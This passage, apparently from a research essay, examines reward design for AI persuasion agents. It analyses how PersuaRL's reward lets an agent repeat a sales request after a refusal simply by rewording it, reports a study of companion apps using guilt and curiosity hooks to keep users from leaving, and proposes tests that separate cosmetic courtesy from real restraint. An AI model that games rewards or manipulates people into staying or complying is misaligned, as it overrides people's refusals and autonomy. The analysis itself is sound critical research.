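Tone may be one of the weaker biases, though. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports how much seven biases shifted judges' scores on nine sets of questions. In one of two conditions, emotional tone lowered scores by 0.07 on average, the smallest shift of the seven. The largest, 1.56, came from the bandwagon bias, a tendency to follow what other people supposedly think. In the other condition, tone raised scores by 0.02 to 0.34.

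These figures may not apply to persuasion. Many of the questions had correct answers, so a judge could check the reply against something besides its tone. A judge that scores empathy has no correct answer to check against. It is also instructed to reward sympathetic wording, so giving points for "I completely understand" would follow its instructions, but it would be a mistake if the rest of the reply showed no understanding.

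A soft term could even increase the pressure if it rewards length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models, like language-model judges, favour longer responses. A polite goodbye is usually shorter than a second request with an apology, a compliment and a new reason to give. If the extra length adds 0.2 points to the second request's score, the courtesy term rewards the agent for continuing to ask.

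### PersuaRL

*PersuaRL*, whose agent sells motor insurance, shows how far a reward can be from its developers' stated aims. Their ethics statement promises persuasion that preserves the user's autonomy, "without applying coercive or repetitive pressure". The reward has five terms:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement strategy | 0.15 | Fit between the reply and the persuasion strategy inferred from the customer's message |
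| Intent | 0.15 | Fit between the reply and the customer's inferred intent |
| Context | 0.20 | Similarity to the conversation, especially the customer's last message |
| Non-repetition | 0.15 | Share of words that differ from the agent's previous reply |
| Judge | 0.35 | Persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement |

None of the reward terms measures consent or coercion. The developers chose the weights by perplexity, as the 2022 teams did. The second-best set of weights scored only 0.00003 worse, even though it gave the judge a weight of 0.2 and doubled the weight on intent to 0.3.

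The non-repetition term comes closest to the promise about repetitive pressure. It equals 1 minus the word-overlap score used in PEPDS. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I set up full cover for your car today?" The customer declines, and the agent replies, "Ready to protect those Sunday drives with our complete plan?" The two requests have no words in common, so the second gets the maximum score of 1. In the notation of the separation argument, this term is a pure g(w), so the agent can repeat a request without lowering its score as long as it changes the words.

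The system also has no category for refusals. Its intent classifier must assign every customer message to one of six intents: requesting a quote, asking about coverage, asking about price, asking for more information, expressing a concern or confirming interest. It would probably classify "No thanks, I've decided against it" as a concern, which would encourage the agent to try to resolve it.

The judge's rubric gives 5 points to a reply that is emotionally intelligent, "reframes the product as essential" and guides the customer towards the next step. A reply that is only persuasive and empathetic gets 4. A friendly acceptance of a refusal fits neither description. The printed template has a slot for the agent's reply but none for the customer's message, so if the developers used it as printed, the judge's input did not include the customer's refusal.

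Adding a refusal term to this reward might not help much. Reinforcement learning trains only a selector, which chooses among four helper models that cover strategy, intent, key terms and the customer's mood. The model that writes the replies is trained separately to reproduce the gold responses. A refusal term could therefore change which helper's output reaches the reply model, but that model would learn to stop pressing the customer mainly from recorded agents who stopped.

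Human raters scored the agents for "resistance handling", or how well a reply deals with hesitation and objections without being confrontational or dismissive. With a small Llama model, the score rose from 2.94 out of 5 without training to 3.38 after imitation of the recorded dialogues and 4.46 with the full method. The increase may well reflect more considerate wording. But the term "resistance handling" implies that resistance is something for the agent to overcome, and a high score doesn't show that the agent accepts a "no".

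The evaluation could hardly have shown this, because both training and testing used recorded histories. After each of the agent's replies, the conversation continues as if the agent had given the gold response. The agent therefore never sees how a person reacts to its pressure, whether by getting annoyed, giving in or leaving. The developers acknowledge that they tested no live conversations and leave user studies to future work.

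In one of the paper's own error examples, from a test on travel sales, the agent keeps its sympathetic wording but loses track of what it is selling. A customer can't afford $19,000 for a wildlife tour and asks for $18,000. The agent says that it understands the customer's concerns about the price, then offers to find "the right coverage for your needs", as if it were selling insurance. The reward may not have caused this error, because the writing model imitates recorded insurance agents, who often use similar phrases.

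### Friendly replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, can use warm language to hold people back when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps after short conversations. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, had no manipulative replies.

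The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. Three of them show the pattern:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
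| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The first reply is kind and lets the person go, so warmth doesn't have to come with pressure. The third is also polite, but it kept people talking the longest. People who received it sent about 16 times as many messages as those who received the first reply (the abstract gives a maximum of 14 times). In a sample of people who kept talking, 4.1% reacted negatively to the third reply, compared with 20.8% for the needy one. A politeness score would therefore probably be higher for the most effective tactic than for the cruder ones.

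Curiosity explained part of the effect of the third message, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. People didn't stay because they enjoyed it. Guilt didn't explain the effect either, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot after 15 minutes. In the continued conversations, 75.4% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it. One person reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

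People may feel obliged to respond politely to warmth even when they are trying to get away, and this applies to persuasion too. But saying goodbye is different from refusing to donate, and the participants had to choose their goodbyes from a list. The audit also doesn't cover how the companies trained their apps, so we can't tell from it whether a soft term produced the manipulative replies.

An agent that behaves well by one measure may also behave badly by another. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) examined language models in longer persuasive conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest model at refusing unethical persuasion tasks, yet it used unethical strategies heavily. Models could also behave worse when the persuader stood to benefit from succeeding or was under pressure to succeed. A reward for donations creates a similar incentive, though the study compared existing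 models and did not train any with soft terms. Its results suggest that developers can't use an agent's politeness, or even its willingness to refuse unethical tasks, to predict how it will treat someone who resists.

### Why courtesy may still be worth rewarding

A reward term that changes only the wording can still be useful. Most people would rather hear "Could you manage 50 cents?" than "Give 50 cents, then", even if they would prefer not to be asked. If an agent is going to make a request anyway, courtesy spares the persuadee some embarrassment. This matters most for the first request, which is often legitimate. A charity that rewards its agent for politeness there treats people better, whether or not it raises more money.

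After a refusal, the benefit is less clear. The kind version is more pleasant to read but may be harder to turn down, because the woman now has to disappoint someone who has just sympathised with her. She could easily leave a blunt agent without saying goodbye. If she gives in to the kind one to avoid disappointing it, the courtesy has harmed her.

Reward terms tied to the persuadee's state have a better chance of changing the agent's conduct. An agent penalised for the pressure a persuadee feels can learn to ask less often, or it can learn phrases that only sound less pressing, such as the PROBE-RPO agent's phrases leaving the choice to the persuadee. The outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The agent will probably learn the softer wording first, because it can change its wording without losing donations.

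Rewarding warmth may also encourage the agent to stop if warm replies in the reference model's training data tend to accept a "no", at least while the penalty for drifting from that model is strong. But the rewriting step in PEPDS, which only edits finished replies, once added a new request. A change meant for tone can therefore increase or reduce pressure, so developers have to measure its effects.

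### Testing for a cosmetic term

The most direct test is to train the agent twice, with and without the soft term, and keep everything else the same. Both versions then get the same refusals, and annotators who don't know which version they are reading count the requests that follow. They should count a request for a smaller sum, a new appeal or a "quick question" about the person's reasons as continued persuasion. Agents that rarely ask openly would also need checking, since they may get few refusals.

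Suppose the ordinary agent asks again after 40% of refusals. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% in the agent trained with the soft term, researchers would need about 350 refusals from each agent. They would also need to train each agent several times, because two training runs of the same agent can differ by more than the effect of the soft term. Simulated persuadees make this practical, and a smaller trial with people could check the result.

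A test of perceived pressure has to separate tone from substance. Researchers can ask people to rate how pressuring the replies are, then have a language model remove the warmth and ask a new group to rate the neutral versions. The possible results, with invented ratings from 1 (no pressure) to 5, would look like this:

| Agent | Original replies | Neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the soft term | 3.6 | 3.7 |
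| With a cosmetic term | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| With a term that changes conduct | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The cosmetic term improves the ratings only while the warm wording remains. An earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes instructions that could serve as a starting point for removing that wording. They tell a model to remove empathy, encouragement and words such as "we" and "together" while preserving all the facts. For persuasion, the model must also preserve every request, sum and deadline. It should keep "you can say no" because this tells the person about their options, though the original instructions would probably remove it as reassurance.

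Neutral text is hard to produce. In *Bias Beneath the Tone*, Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui (2025) generated dialogues with a language model and found a consistent tone even in the set meant to be neutral. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of the neutral text for leftover warmth and missing requests before trusting the ratings.

The private survey proposed earlier can also compare the two versions if the researchers randomly assign people to them. It could also ask whether people felt guilty about ending the conversation. If people feel less pressure but the number of repeated requests doesn't fall, the term is still cosmetic, though it has made the experience less unpleasant. It may also have made people less alert to the pressure, so their later opinion matters too.

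A week after the conversation, the charity could ask donors whether they would make the same decision again and offer a refund without further questions. Some people will keep a donation they regret because asking for the money back is awkward, so the survey answers matter as well as the refunds. The comparison should cover everyone who talked to each agent, since a pushier agent also brings in more donors. If 100 people talk to each agent, one might get 30 donations and 2 regrets, and the other 40 donations and 8 regrets. Counting donations alone would favour the second agent, but along with 10 more donations it would produce 6 more people who regretted giving.
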